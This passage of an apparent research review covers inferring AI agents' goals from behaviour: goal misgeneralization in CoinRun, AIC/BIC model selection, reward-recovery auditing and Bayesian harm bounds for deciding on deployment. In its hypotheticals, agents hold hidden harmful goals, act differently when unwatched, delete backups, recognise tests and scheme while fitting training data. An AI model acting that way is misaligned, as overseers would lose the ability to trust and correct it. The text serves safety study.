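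### Several environments, and shifts nobody has specified

Observations from several environments can narrow the range. The paper's second theorem covers an agent grounded in environments where someone imposed part of the new conditions. The observer calculates the worst case for d and the best case for d\* in each environment, then uses the most informative value of each.

Suppose the new hospital will control patients' diet as well as their blood pressure, and the AI also has accurate beliefs about a trial that controlled only diet. If 80 percent of patients in that trial had Z = 1, and their success rates were again 50 percent under treatment 0 and 100 percent under treatment 1, then treatment 1 would make at least 80 percent of patients healthy at the new hospital. Treatment 0 would make at most 60 percent healthy, with 40 percent from the observed group and up to 20 percent from the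 rest. The observer could then rule out treatment 0, even though nobody had observed the AI at the new hospital.

The third theorem shows that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the training data contain. The AI could have any belief about the change, so its preference between any two actions could take any value from −1 to 1. A general warning that deployment will be different therefore gives an observer no basis for a guaranteed prediction.

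Partial information about the change can help. Suppose the AI moves to an older population, and both the AI and the observer know that 90 percent of these patients have Z = 1. Under the paper's fourth theorem, the lowest possible preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 among patients with Z = 1 then rises from −1 to about −0.55, which isn't enough to rule out treatment 0. But the bound is conservative, so the AI may be more predictable than it implies.

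The observer can also narrow the range by knowing about causes, for example that a measured variable accounts for the link between blood pressure and health. Errors in the AI's beliefs widen the range. When the paper allows those beliefs to differ from the training distribution by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of distance between probability distributions, the range of −0.4 to 0.8 becomes about −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI notices only large differences in expected outcomes, one action must beat another by a larger margin before the observer can rule the other out.

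### Wrong beliefs or a different goal?

These bounds describe uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, since the observer knows that the medical AI wants healthy patients. In CoinRun, the main uncertainty was about the goal. The same surprising action can come from the agent's beliefs or from its goal, and what will change the action depends on which of them caused it.

Suppose the coins and the exit were always behind the left door in training, and the observer secretly moves the coins behind the right door. If the agent still goes left, it may want the exit, or it may want the coins and believe they are still on the left. The observer can test which explanation is right by opening both doors so that the agent can see the coins. A coin-seeker should now go right, while an exit-seeker should still go left. The ten-test calculation needs a similar precaution because it assumes that the agent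 knows where each goal is.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also considers a case where the goal is uncertain. The medical AI may have learned to pursue its own idea of health instead of the biomarker its developers measure. If nothing connects the two, the AI's behavior in the new environment is unconstrained. But an AI that did well in training probably learned something closely related to the biomarker.

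Suppose the AI's own standard agrees with the biomarker in at least 90 percent of the training cases where the biomarker indicates health. The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 then lies between −0.64 and 0.82, compared with −0.4 and 0.8 when the goal is known. This calculation allows for every possible relationship between the two standards in the new environment, but the observer still has to justify the 90 percent figure. The medical record alone can't justify it, because the record contains the biomarker but not the AI's own standard.

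## How well do goal-inference methods recover known goals in artificial agents?

To test a goal-inference method, researchers need agents whose goals they already know. The simplest way to get such agents is to simulate them. In a model recovery test, researchers program each agent to follow one of several rules, fit every rule to every agent's behavior, and count how often a criterion such as AIC or BIC selects the rule the agent followed.

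### Recovery rates depend on the simulated agents

The two-door example shows how such a test can favor either criterion. The table gives the share of 1,000-choice records in which each criterion selects the right hypothesis. The error rates are for coins behind the exit door and behind the wrong door.

| Simulated agent | Error rates | AIC is right | BIC is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to coins | 9% and 9% | 84% | 99% |
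| Weak pull toward coins | 7.2% and 10.8% | 72% | 26% |
| Strong pull toward coins | 5% and 13% | over 99% | 97% |

If half the simulated agents are indifferent and half have the weak pull, AIC is right 78 percent of the time and BIC 63 percent. If the strong pull replaces the weak one, AIC is right 92 percent of the time and BIC 98 percent. Observers can therefore use a recovery test to choose a criterion only for agents whose motives are about as strong as the simulated ones, and they are usually trying to find out how strong a trained agent's second motive is.

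### The right rule with the wrong parameters

In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, Poschl (2025) ran a recovery test with AIC. The simulated agents repeatedly chose between two arms that paid out with different probabilities, and could also ask for a hint about which was better. The better arm changed every ten trials in volatile periods and stayed the same in stable ones. All the agents wanted the payout, so the test concerned decision rules rather than goals.

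The simplest rule has one fitted parameter and makes an agent equally decisive at all times. A two-parameter rule makes the agent less decisive when it is unsure which arm is better. A four-parameter rule has the agent mix two profiles, one for volatile periods, when it often asks for hints, and one for stable periods, when it rarely does. Poschl simulated five runs of 400 trials for each rule and reported average AIC scores instead of the number of runs in which each rule scored best.

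AIC recovered two of the three rules. It favored the simplest rule by 8 points when agents followed that rule, and the profile rule by 89 points when they followed that one. But when agents followed the two-parameter rule, AIC favored the simplest rule by 7 points. The simplest rule also predicted held-out choices better, so the complexity penalty wasn't the only reason for the error.

Poschl's version of AIC is unusual because it applies the penalty to scores on held-out trials, which don't need it. The extra penalty didn't change which rule won. Poschl preferred AIC to BIC because the aim was to predict behavior rather than to identify a true model, but BIC's penalty would have led to the same three choices. With 400 trials, it adds at most 18 points for the profile rule's extra parameters, and that rule led in fit by about 95 points. In the other two cases, the simplest rule already fit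 best.

Model selection identified the right rule, but the fits did not recover its parameters. The simulated agents had a decisiveness of 2.0 in volatile periods and 4.0 in stable ones. In a representative run, all five fits put both values at 5.0, the highest the search allowed. The fits also estimated the preference for hints at twice its true strength, at 6.0 in volatile periods and 1.0 in stable ones. Poschl interprets this sixfold difference as evidence that the agents adapt by seeking hints and not by changing how decisive they are. However, the fitted parameter multiplied both preferences by the same factor, so any fit would have shown a sixfold difference. The simulated agents also did change their decisiveness, but the winning model's fits did not show this.

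### Is there a goal at all?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used Bayesian weights for a more basic question, whether something that moves is pursuing a goal. They considered a triangle moving through a small maze with four colored balloons. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate ε. A "device" only reacts to the cell in front of it and its own last move. With equal priors on the two families,

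P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the marginal likelihood of the moves, averaged over the four goals and all values of ε, and M_device is their likelihood averaged over all the ways a device could react.

This calculation penalizes devices for their flexibility. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, so a device can react differently in each of 24 contexts. The first move in a context has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move there, the next probabilities are 2/5, 3/6, and so on, so ten identical moves in one context have a probability of 1 in 286. An agent has the same error rate everywhere. Ten moves that are each the only best step toward a particular balloon have a probability of 1 in 11, or 1 in 44 after multiplying by the prior of 1/4 on that balloon.

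The odds favored an agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and by about 98,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps over a route that needed only 36. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds favored a device by more than 10 million to 1.

The results depended heavily on whether the model allowed the agent to change goals. Orseau and colleagues used a prior under which an agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Unlike the switch distribution, this prior represents a real change of goal. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches lowers the log-probability of its behavior by at most about 4.6 nats over 100 steps. In one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Allowing switches favored the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by about 700 trillion to 1, whereas fixed goals alone would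 have favored the device hypothesis by about a trillion to 1.

The researchers steered the triangle themselves, so there was no independent fact about which balloon was its goal. The results show that the method agrees with how people would describe these paths, but they don't measure how often it recovers a true goal.

### AIC and BIC on a random walk

One of the paths has a known source, since its 100 moves were chosen at random. A device that moves in each direction 25 percent of the time, whatever the context, behaves exactly this way, so the device family includes the true source. Bayes' rule gave devices a probability of 92 percent.

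Orseau and colleagues published how many times the triangle made each move in each context, so AIC and BIC can be calculated for the same path. The device has 24 fitted parameters because the triangle visited eight contexts, while an agent pursuing a given balloon has one. In the table, AIC and BIC are halved to put them on the same scale as the negative log marginal likelihood, and lower values are better. The agent's AIC and BIC are estimated from its published marginal likelihood.

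| Method | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal likelihood | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% |
| AIC | 142.4 | 142 to 143 | Nearly tied |
| BIC | 173.6 | 143 to 144 | Agent, by over a trillion to 1 |

BIC assigns almost all the probability to the wrong hypothesis. Its approximation needs a long record, but this triangle visited each context only 4 to 17 times. BIC also bases the penalty for each parameter on all 99 recorded moves. Counting only the visits to that parameter's own context lowers the device's score to 147.3, which is much closer to the exact value but still favors the agent. This single path is not enough to rank the methods in general, but it shows that BIC can approximate the marginal likelihood poorly when one hypothesis has dozens of parameters and the record is short.

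Giving each direction a probability of 25 percent would have scored 137.2, better than either family. Poschl's test had a similar result. Two kinds of simulated agent followed simple learning rules that weren't on the list, and none of the listed rules predicted their choices better than guessing among the four possible actions. For one kind, the AIC scores still convert to Akaike weights of 62 percent for the simplest rule and 38 percent for the next. An observer can catch such cases by adding random guessing to the list of hypotheses.

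### Predicting actions in a new place

More recent methods can generate their own hypotheses. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, which uses a language model to write short Python programs that could explain an agent's moves. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, assuming the agent departs from its program with a small probability ε. A program might specify that the agent patrols the edge of the grid, but not the purpose of the patrol.

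The main test used ten scripts that the researchers wrote for agents in a grid world, from simple patrols to searching for all the green blocks. To test whether ROTE's programs also worked in a new grid, they gave ROTE 20 steps of an agent's behavior in one grid and had it predict the agent's next ten actions in another, without updating the weights. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid, but it beat all three rival methods: a network trained to imitate the agents, a language model that predicted actions directly, and a method that inferred goals and beliefs using a language model.

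The results from Jha and colleagues are good evidence that Bayesian weights can support predictions in new places, at least when those places follow the same rules as the old ones. They are much weaker evidence about goals, because Jha and colleagues knew each agent's true script but scored only the predicted actions, not whether the leading program matched the script. A program that patrols the edge could predict many of the same moves as one that searches the edge for blocks.

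A comparison with human forecasters suggests that ROTE is better at predicting routines than goal-directed behavior. Both predicted the actions of people acting out the ten scripts. ROTE matched the forecasters overall and did better on repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and down otherwise, but the forecasters were much better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

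ROTE's accuracy also depended on the kind of programs it could use as hypotheses. In a household simulator, the researchers used ROTE to predict which of 19 tools an agent controlled by a language model would use next. Restricting the programs to a fixed set of states, with rules for moving between them, made these predictions significantly worse, but it did not worsen predictions for the scripted agents in the grid.

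### Good destination forecasts with poor belief estimates

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested goal inference and belief inference separately in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. On each walk, a simulated pedestrian went to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. A neural network learned to infer the preferences, beliefs and destination from training data on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, which also included the true answers. They then tested the network on new pedestrians and on new combinations of false beliefs.

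After seeing half of a walk, the network identified the destination 36 percent of the time for both familiar and new pedestrians, compared with about 4 percent for random guessing. After seeing the whole walk, it was right 56 percent of the time for familiar pedestrians and 57 percent for new ones. New combinations of false beliefs lowered the figure for familiar pedestrians to 52 percent. The network clearly generalized beyond the pedestrians it was trained on, though every test used the same simulator.

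The researchers also tested a Bayesian method that weighted the 24 destinations using a nearly correct model of how the pedestrians chose routes. Halfway through a walk, it identified 35 percent of destinations, about as many as the network, but after a complete walk it identified 93 percent. Part of its advantage over the network at that point comes from the network's design, which averages information over the whole route and so dilutes the last step, where the pedestrian arrives. Still, an accurate planning assumption can help considerably, though an observer of a trained AI agent rarely has one.

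The belief estimates were much worse. The network was right about 76 percent of the places, but answering "open" every time would have been right at least 79 percent of the time, since a pedestrian believed at most 5 of the 24 places were closed. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of closures a method finds with the share of its reported closures that are correct. The network's F1 score for closures reached 40 percent early in training but fell to 33 percent in the version that best predicted destinations. Doering and colleagues attribute the decline to training that increasingly favored destination accuracy.

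Poor belief estimates barely worsen ordinary predictions. A version of the network with no belief component came within one percentage point of the full version at predicting destinations. But beliefs matter when predicting what the agent would do if it learned something new. The researchers changed the network's belief estimate so that the pedestrian believed its destination was closed. Pedestrians in the simulator never choose a place they believe is closed, so the probability of that destination should have dropped to zero. On average, it dropped by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones.

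In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change to the simulated pedestrian and let it choose again. The network's first choice matched the pedestrian's new destination in only 6 to 9 percent of cases when beliefs changed and 9 to 22 percent when preferences changed. The right destination was among the network's top five in 33 to 47 percent of cases, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to rely on.

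### Recovering a language model's training reward

Researchers can't program a goal directly into a language model, but they can know the reward used to train it. In 2024, Joselowitz and coauthors used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct such rewards. According to *The Alignment Auditor*, that work estimated a reward but did not resolve how many other rewards would fit equally well. Five of the seven researchers on the 2024 work later developed the Auditor, which estimates a posterior distribution over rewards instead.

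To test it, they trained several language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The Auditor then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. Its likelihood is a softmax rule with two options:

P(trained model's response is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

Here o⁺ is the trained model's response, o⁻ is the original model's, R is the inferred reward and α is a fixed constant. R is a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal activity, and the posterior describes the uncertainty about those weights.

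The inferred reward favored the trained model's response in 75 percent of pairs for a version of Llama with one billion parameters and 77 percent for a version with eight billion. The researchers also checked how well the inferred reward agreed with the classifier. It correctly ranked a randomly chosen toxic text against a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 83 percent of the time for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger one. On a separate task, where the training reward was for helpfulness, the figure was 70 percent for both models. The Auditor therefore recovered a good approximation of one simple training reward and a rougher approximation of a more complicated one.

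A narrower posterior was not always more accurate. When the researchers processed the data in five rounds instead of one, the volume of plausible weights shrank by a factor of about 10¹⁵². The ranking of toxic and non-toxic texts improved from 80 to 83 percent, but accuracy on pairs fell from 76 to 75 percent. Under exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the final posterior, so unless the five-round version used more data, its extra certainty came from the approximation.

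The uncertainty estimates were useful for spotting unusual text. After the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the altered cases from the normal ones far better than a toxicity score did. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. But much of that correlation is built in, because uncertainty about the weights in a weighted sum matters more when the features are far from average. High variance is a reason to distrust the inferred reward for a text, but the reward may still be right.

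The most demanding test was to retrain the original model on the inferred reward. Optimizing a reward pushes a model toward responses unlike those in the data, where a flawed reward can fail. The reward from the first round failed, and the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote coherent text, and its toxicity on held-out prompts fell about as much as with the true reward.

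This is stronger evidence than accuracy on pairs, but it is evidence about the training reward, and the trained model may have learned a different goal that also reduces toxicity on these prompts. For example, the CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins, but an auditor who perfectly recovered that reward would still have been wrong about where the agent would go.

### A known goal and a useless key

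Researchers can also specify a goal in a prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, had to reach a marked square in a grid. The researchers measured how closely the model's actions followed this goal, but didn't infer the goal itself. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, but larger grids and more obstacles led to more mistakes.

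In grids with a locked door and a key, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up that key in 67 percent of runs.

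This resembles the two-door example, with a key in place of the coins. An observer who assumed that the model sought the marked square and made random mistakes would miss the pattern in those mistakes. A second parameter for attraction to keys could capture that pattern but wouldn't show why the model approaches keys. It might have learned to collect keys whenever they appear, or it might wrongly assume that a key is needed for something.

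Evidence from inside the network can help with this kind of question. The researchers trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map, so a move that looks wrong on the real grid may be reasonable given where the model represents the goal. The model's activity carried more information about the layout and longer plans before it reasoned about its move, and more about the next step afterward.

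### AIC and BIC have not faced the same trained agent

The table compares what the six studies tested.

| Study | What it scored | New situations? | True goal known independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poschl | Action prediction and recovery of decision rules | No, held-out trials of the same task | Yes, but all agents had the same goal |
| Orseau and colleagues | Fit to the observed path | No | No |
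| Jha and colleagues | Action prediction | Yes, new grids | Yes for scripted agents, but they didn't score its recovery |
| *The Alignment Auditor* | Preference prediction and reward recovery | Partly, held-out and altered prompts | The training reward was known |
| Doering and colleagues | Recovery of destinations, preferences and beliefs | Yes, new pedestrians and false beliefs | Yes |
| *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* | Agreement of actions with a given goal | Yes, altered grids | Yes, from the prompt |

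None of these studies compares AIC and BIC weights on a trained agent's goal. Using one instead of the other would not change the relative weights of the balloons in the triangle's maze, or of ROTE's programs, because each hypothesis has just one error rate, so either criterion would penalize them all equally.

An informative comparison of AIC and BIC would need goal hypotheses with different numbers of parameters. Researchers could train agents to reach a marked square, with an extra reward for keys that is zero for some agents, small for others and large for the rest. They could compute each criterion's weight for a second motive from ordinary runs, then test the agents in new grids where the keys are far from the route to the square. Rewarding an agent for keys doesn't guarantee that it wants them, so its choices in the new grids would show which criterion had been right about it.

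## Which weighting suits which use of a goal hypothesis?

People can use the same list of goal hypotheses for different purposes, and the weights should suit the purpose. A scheduler may want to know how many mistakes an agent will make next month, an investigator may want to know why it deleted a file, and a developer may want to know whether to release the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether science should aim at prediction or truth, and about whether a goal is anything more than a useful way to predict an agent.

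### When a false model is the better forecaster

Philosophers traditionally held that data alone can't determine what kind of curve to draw through scattered points, so the choice must rest on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory. Forster and Sober, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), argued that scientists can also base the choice on Akaike's theorem, which lets them estimate from the data how accurately each kind of curve will predict.

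Sober later wrote in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that AIC "embodies an instrumentalist epistemology". Instrumentalists judge a theory by how well it works as a tool. A model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than one known to be true, as H1 was for an agent with a slight pull toward coins.

Sober used AIC to compare hypotheses about a chimpanzee's motives in an invented experiment. The chimpanzee can feed itself, a second chimpanzee, both or neither, with equal effort. It feeds both 49 percent of the time, only itself 46 percent, only the other 3 percent and neither 2 percent. A purely selfish model leaves out the effect on the other chimpanzee, and adding an altruistic motive takes one more parameter. Sober notes that which model scores better depends on the number of observations. Even if the chimpanzee's motives and these exact frequencies stay the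 same, AIC favors pure selfishness up to about 780 choices and a mixture of motives after that, while BIC switches at about 3,100.

In one of the real experiments behind this example, pooled data from six chimpanzees showed no concern for others, although two of the six showed possible signs of altruism. Sober considers these results compatible, because one model can best predict the group and another an individual. A developer could similarly use one model to forecast the average behavior of many agents, but that model wouldn't show whether a particular agent has a second motive.

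AIC also ignores differences between causes that don't change the number of parameters. Sober used it to compare two explanations of why a subordinate chimpanzee prefers food that a dominant one can't see. In the first, which has two parameters, the subordinate acts on beliefs about what the dominant has seen. In the second, which has six, it follows a separate rule for each physical cue. If they fit about equally well, the first gets the better AIC score. But Sober acknowledges that one could add beliefs about the physical cues to the first explanation without adding any parameters, if each cause always produces the next. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that Sober's approach doesn't adequately answer the "logical problem", the objection that rules about observable cues can explain whatever beliefs about other minds can.

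Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, objects that predictive accuracy is a lesser goal than truth. The Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone is false, but it correctly predicts that fertile and barren seasons will keep alternating. There may also be nothing left to predict, as when archaeologists who have mapped all the bone fragments at a site want to know whether the fragments came from one source or two. Someone investigating an agent that its developer has permanently shut down is in a similar position and needs a truth-oriented weight.

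Norton also argues that AIC is truth-oriented, because the true probability distribution has the highest expected log-likelihood. The argument holds for the distribution of behavior in the recorded mix of situations, but not for the agent's motives, since a hypothesis with a spurious second motive can predict probabilities very close to the true ones.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Prediction and truth would be harder to separate if having a goal were a matter of being predictable in a certain way. Dennett (1981) defends a view of this kind in *True Believers*. In what he calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. According to Dennett, a system really has a belief if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation of its behavior.

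If we assume that a lectern wants to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett still doesn't count the lectern as an agent, because the assumption adds nothing to what people could already predict.

Dennett also rejects the view that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. He argues that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

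Two interpretations may still work about equally well, and in that case Dennett thinks no further fact determines which is right. He considers this a negligible problem in practice for human beings, because few interpretations fit a system that can sense and do many things. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank, but a device that also recognized shivering people, checked the weather stripping and bought boiler fuel would have few other uses. The CoinRun agent was more like the simple thermostat on its training levels, where more than one goal fit its behavior.

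Dennett's view favors AIC less than it might seem to. On his view, the best interpretation must predict a system's behavior reliably and across many circumstances, but AIC estimates performance only on more data from the same source. "Go right" is a better interpretation of the CoinRun agent than "get the coin" because it better predicts what the agent did after researchers moved the coin.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

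Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They criticize a measure by MacDermott and coauthors that scores how well an agent's actions fit the hypothesis that it is optimizing a given goal. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering fits that goal perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard think technical problems like this are easy to fix.

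They consider it much harder to decide how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition, such as eating the cheese today, produces another goal that may fit the same behavior.

Looking inside the system is also difficult, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough data, these classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into groups, and a method that uses a network's activity instead of its raw weights might succeed.

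They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system. They accept such measures as tools if researchers state the assumptions, but recommend studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in realistic simulations of several interacting agents. They concede that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

Their argument is strongest against the idea that an agent has one goal that a perfect instrument would reveal, and much weaker against comparisons of precise hypotheses. Once an observer has fixed a choice rule and a set of test levels, there is an objective answer to whether "get the coin" or "go right" better predicts the agent's moves on those levels. An observer can also make a vague goal more specific by testing, for example, whether the mouse still comes for a different kind of cheese.

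### Is the cause of behavior just another prediction?

A realist about goals would say that prediction isn't enough, because whatever causes an agent's behavior also determines what it will do in situations nobody has recorded. An observer who is right about the cause, and hasn't just summarized the training record, can foresee that the agent will run past the coin.

An instrumentalist can reply that this is still prediction, over a wider range of situations. That is largely correct, but it removes the main reason for using AIC to attribute goals. If a goal hypothesis has to predict behavior in new situations, a good score on the old mix of situations isn't enough, so the instrumentalist needs reasonable priors and tests that separate the hypotheses as much as the realist does.

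The two sides still disagree about hypotheses that predict the same behavior in every possible situation. A realist might say that one of these hypotheses is true, but no decision about how to control the agent could depend on which one it is. An overseer can therefore leave that dispute open and ask how probable a particular harmful action is, such as deleting the backups, since there is a fact about whether the agent will do that even if there is none about its ultimate goal.

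Akaike or stacking weights suit a routine forecast in familiar conditions. A scheduler who wants to predict next month's number of mistakes, for example, doesn't need to know the agent's goal.

### Deciding whether to deploy an agent

Suppose deployment gains 1 unit if the agent is safe and loses 20 if it has a harmful goal. If p is the probability of the harmful goal, then

expected value = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p

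This is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If the pull toward coins were the harmful goal, its Akaike weight of 73 percent and its BIC weight of 19 percent would both far exceed this limit, so the developer would hold the agent back either way. The two weights would lead to different decisions only if the possible loss were between about 0.4 and 4.3 units.

But an Akaike weight doesn't belong in this formula, which requires the probability that the agent has the harmful goal. The weight concerns which fitted hypothesis would best predict more data from the same source. Because H2 always fits at least as well as H1, its Akaike weight against H1 can't fall below 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. A developer who used that weight would never deploy the agent, even after a million choices with no sign of the second motive.

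The result would also depend on how many parameters the observer used to describe the harmful goal. If the description had three extra parameters instead of one and none of them improved the fit, the Akaike weight would be 4.7 percent, just low enough for deployment.

Burnham and Anderson's "savvy" prior would turn the Akaike weight into a posterior probability. But it assigns a second motive a higher probability the longer the record is, so it is unsuitable for decisions about safety.

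A posterior probability suits this decision, but it requires defensible priors. With BIC's Bayes factor of 0.23, the developer should deploy if the prior probability of the second motive is below about 18 percent. If the developer instead expects any pull to be modest, with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for λ, the limit is about 3.4 percent. At a prior probability of 10 percent, the developer should therefore deploy under the first calculation but not under the second.

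The record also has to contain evidence about the harm. In the camera example, BIC gives a weight of 3 percent to the hypothesis that the agent follows a separate rule when unwatched. This is below the 4.8 percent limit, so using BIC would lead to deployment even if that rule were harmful and nobody had any data on what the agent does unwatched.

Since the list may not include the true goal, the observer should reserve some probability for goals that aren't on it. Suppose the harmful goal has a posterior probability of 4 percent among the listed hypotheses, which would be low enough to release the agent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true goal is missing from the list, and a fifth of such goals would be equally harmful, the total is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.6 percent, and the developer should withhold the agent. The observer can't get these two extra figures from the behavioral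 record, but leaving them out amounts to setting them to zero.

Finally, a harmful goal doesn't always lead to harm, and a harmless one can lead to accidents. A better calculation uses the probability of the harm itself:

P(harm) = Σ P(Hᵢ | D) × P(harm | Hᵢ, deployment)

The second factor depends on the situations the agent will meet and what it will be able to do in them. An observer can't determine it from the agent's error rate in training.

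The same calculation shows how much a test could be worth. At a probability of 19 percent, a developer without a test does best to withhold the agent, which has a value of 0. A test that always revealed the harmful goal would let the developer deploy the agent in the other 81 percent of cases, for an average gain of 0.81 units. At a probability of 1 percent, the test would add only about 0.2 units, because the developer would deploy the agent anyway. Real tests are worth less, especially if the agent can recognize them.

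### Estimating the chance of one harmful action

AIC scores a hypothesis on all of an agent's behavior, but a developer may care about only one action. In 2003, Gerda Claeskens and Nils Lid Hjort introduced the focused information criterion for such cases. The analyst chooses a quantity of interest, called the focus, and each model produces an estimate of it. The criterion selects the model whose estimate has the lowest estimated mean squared error:

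mean squared error = variance + bias²

Simple models usually have less variance and more bias than detailed ones. One way to estimate a simple model's squared bias is to square the difference between its estimate and the most detailed model's, then subtract the amount expected from chance alone.

When two models differ by one parameter, as H1 and H2 do, this criterion usually agrees with AIC in large samples. They can disagree when the models differ by more parameters. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks in each of ten folders. It wrongly deletes a file 34 times in the backup folder and about 20 times in each of the others, or 214 times in all. One model has a single deletion rate for all the folders, and the other has a separate rate for each. With ordinary chance variation among the other nine folders, the ten-rate model improves the fit by about 15 points on AIC's scale, but its extra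 parameters add a penalty of 18, so AIC selects the single-rate model.

The table shows the results for two different focuses. The errors are the square roots of the estimated mean squared errors.

| Focus | Single-rate model | Ten-rate model | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion rate in the backup folder | 2.1%, error 1.2 points | 3.4%, error 0.6 points | Ten rates |
| Deletion rate in a folder with 20 deletions | 2.1%, error 0.1 points | 2.0%, error 0.4 points | Single rate |

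A developer who can tolerate a 3 percent deletion rate in the backup folder would approve the agent if they used the model AIC selects, but reject it if they used the model the focused criterion selects. The focused criterion doesn't treat either model as true, and it can select different models for different questions about the same agent.

An observer who suspected in advance that backups were special could have listed a third model with a separate rate for that folder only, and AIC would have selected it. The focused criterion is useful when nobody has thought of the right intermediate model, but its estimate of bias relies on the ten-rate model being adequate. Mean squared error also penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, although underestimating the danger is usually the worse mistake when the harm is 20 times as large as the gain from safe operation.

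### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious use of posterior probabilities. A safeguard blocks an action if the chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently probable theory, even if the average over all theories is acceptable. These theories describe how the world produces observations, and a goal hypothesis can serve as one if it also specifies what the agent will do in deployment.

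Their first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that every theory on a countable list gives a different distribution, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. For each proposed action, the observer finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. After enough data, that theory's predicted chance of harm is at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

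Goals that fit the record equally well violate the assumption that their distributions differ. Suppose a safe goal has a posterior probability of 90 percent and predicts a 1 percent chance of harm in deployment, while a harmful goal has a posterior probability of 10 percent and predicts an 8 percent chance. Multiplying each goal's posterior by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.009 and 0.008, so the first method picks the safe goal and gives a limit of 1 percent. If the harmful goal is the true one, the real chance is 8 percent, and more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

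The second theorem drops the assumptions of independence and different distributions. The observer ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories above it. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those the observer keeps. The highest chance of harm predicted by any of them is then at least as high as the true chance, for every action and at every time.

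The proof works because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average. If the theory's prior is 10 percent, the reciprocal starts at 10, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 (a posterior of 0.5 percent) is at most 10/200, or 5 percent.

In the example, with δ set at 5 percent, α has to be below 0.5 percent to cover the harmful goal. The observer then keeps both goals and reports a limit of 8 percent, which is too high for deployment under the 4.8 percent rule. The average chance of harm is only 1.7 percent, so the expected-value formula would favor deployment. An observer who trusts the posterior should use the average. The limit suits an observer who wants protection even if an improbable goal is the true one, and who accepts losing some worthwhile uses of the agent.

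Nobody knows which theory is true, so the observer has to set α low enough to cover the least probable theory that matters. A theory with a prior of 1 in 1,000 requires an α below 0.005 percent. An α that low may easily let in a far-fetched theory under which almost every action is dangerous. For the fitness-seeker and the schemer that fit training equally well, the limit would be the harm expected from the schemer, unless the schemer's prior is very low.

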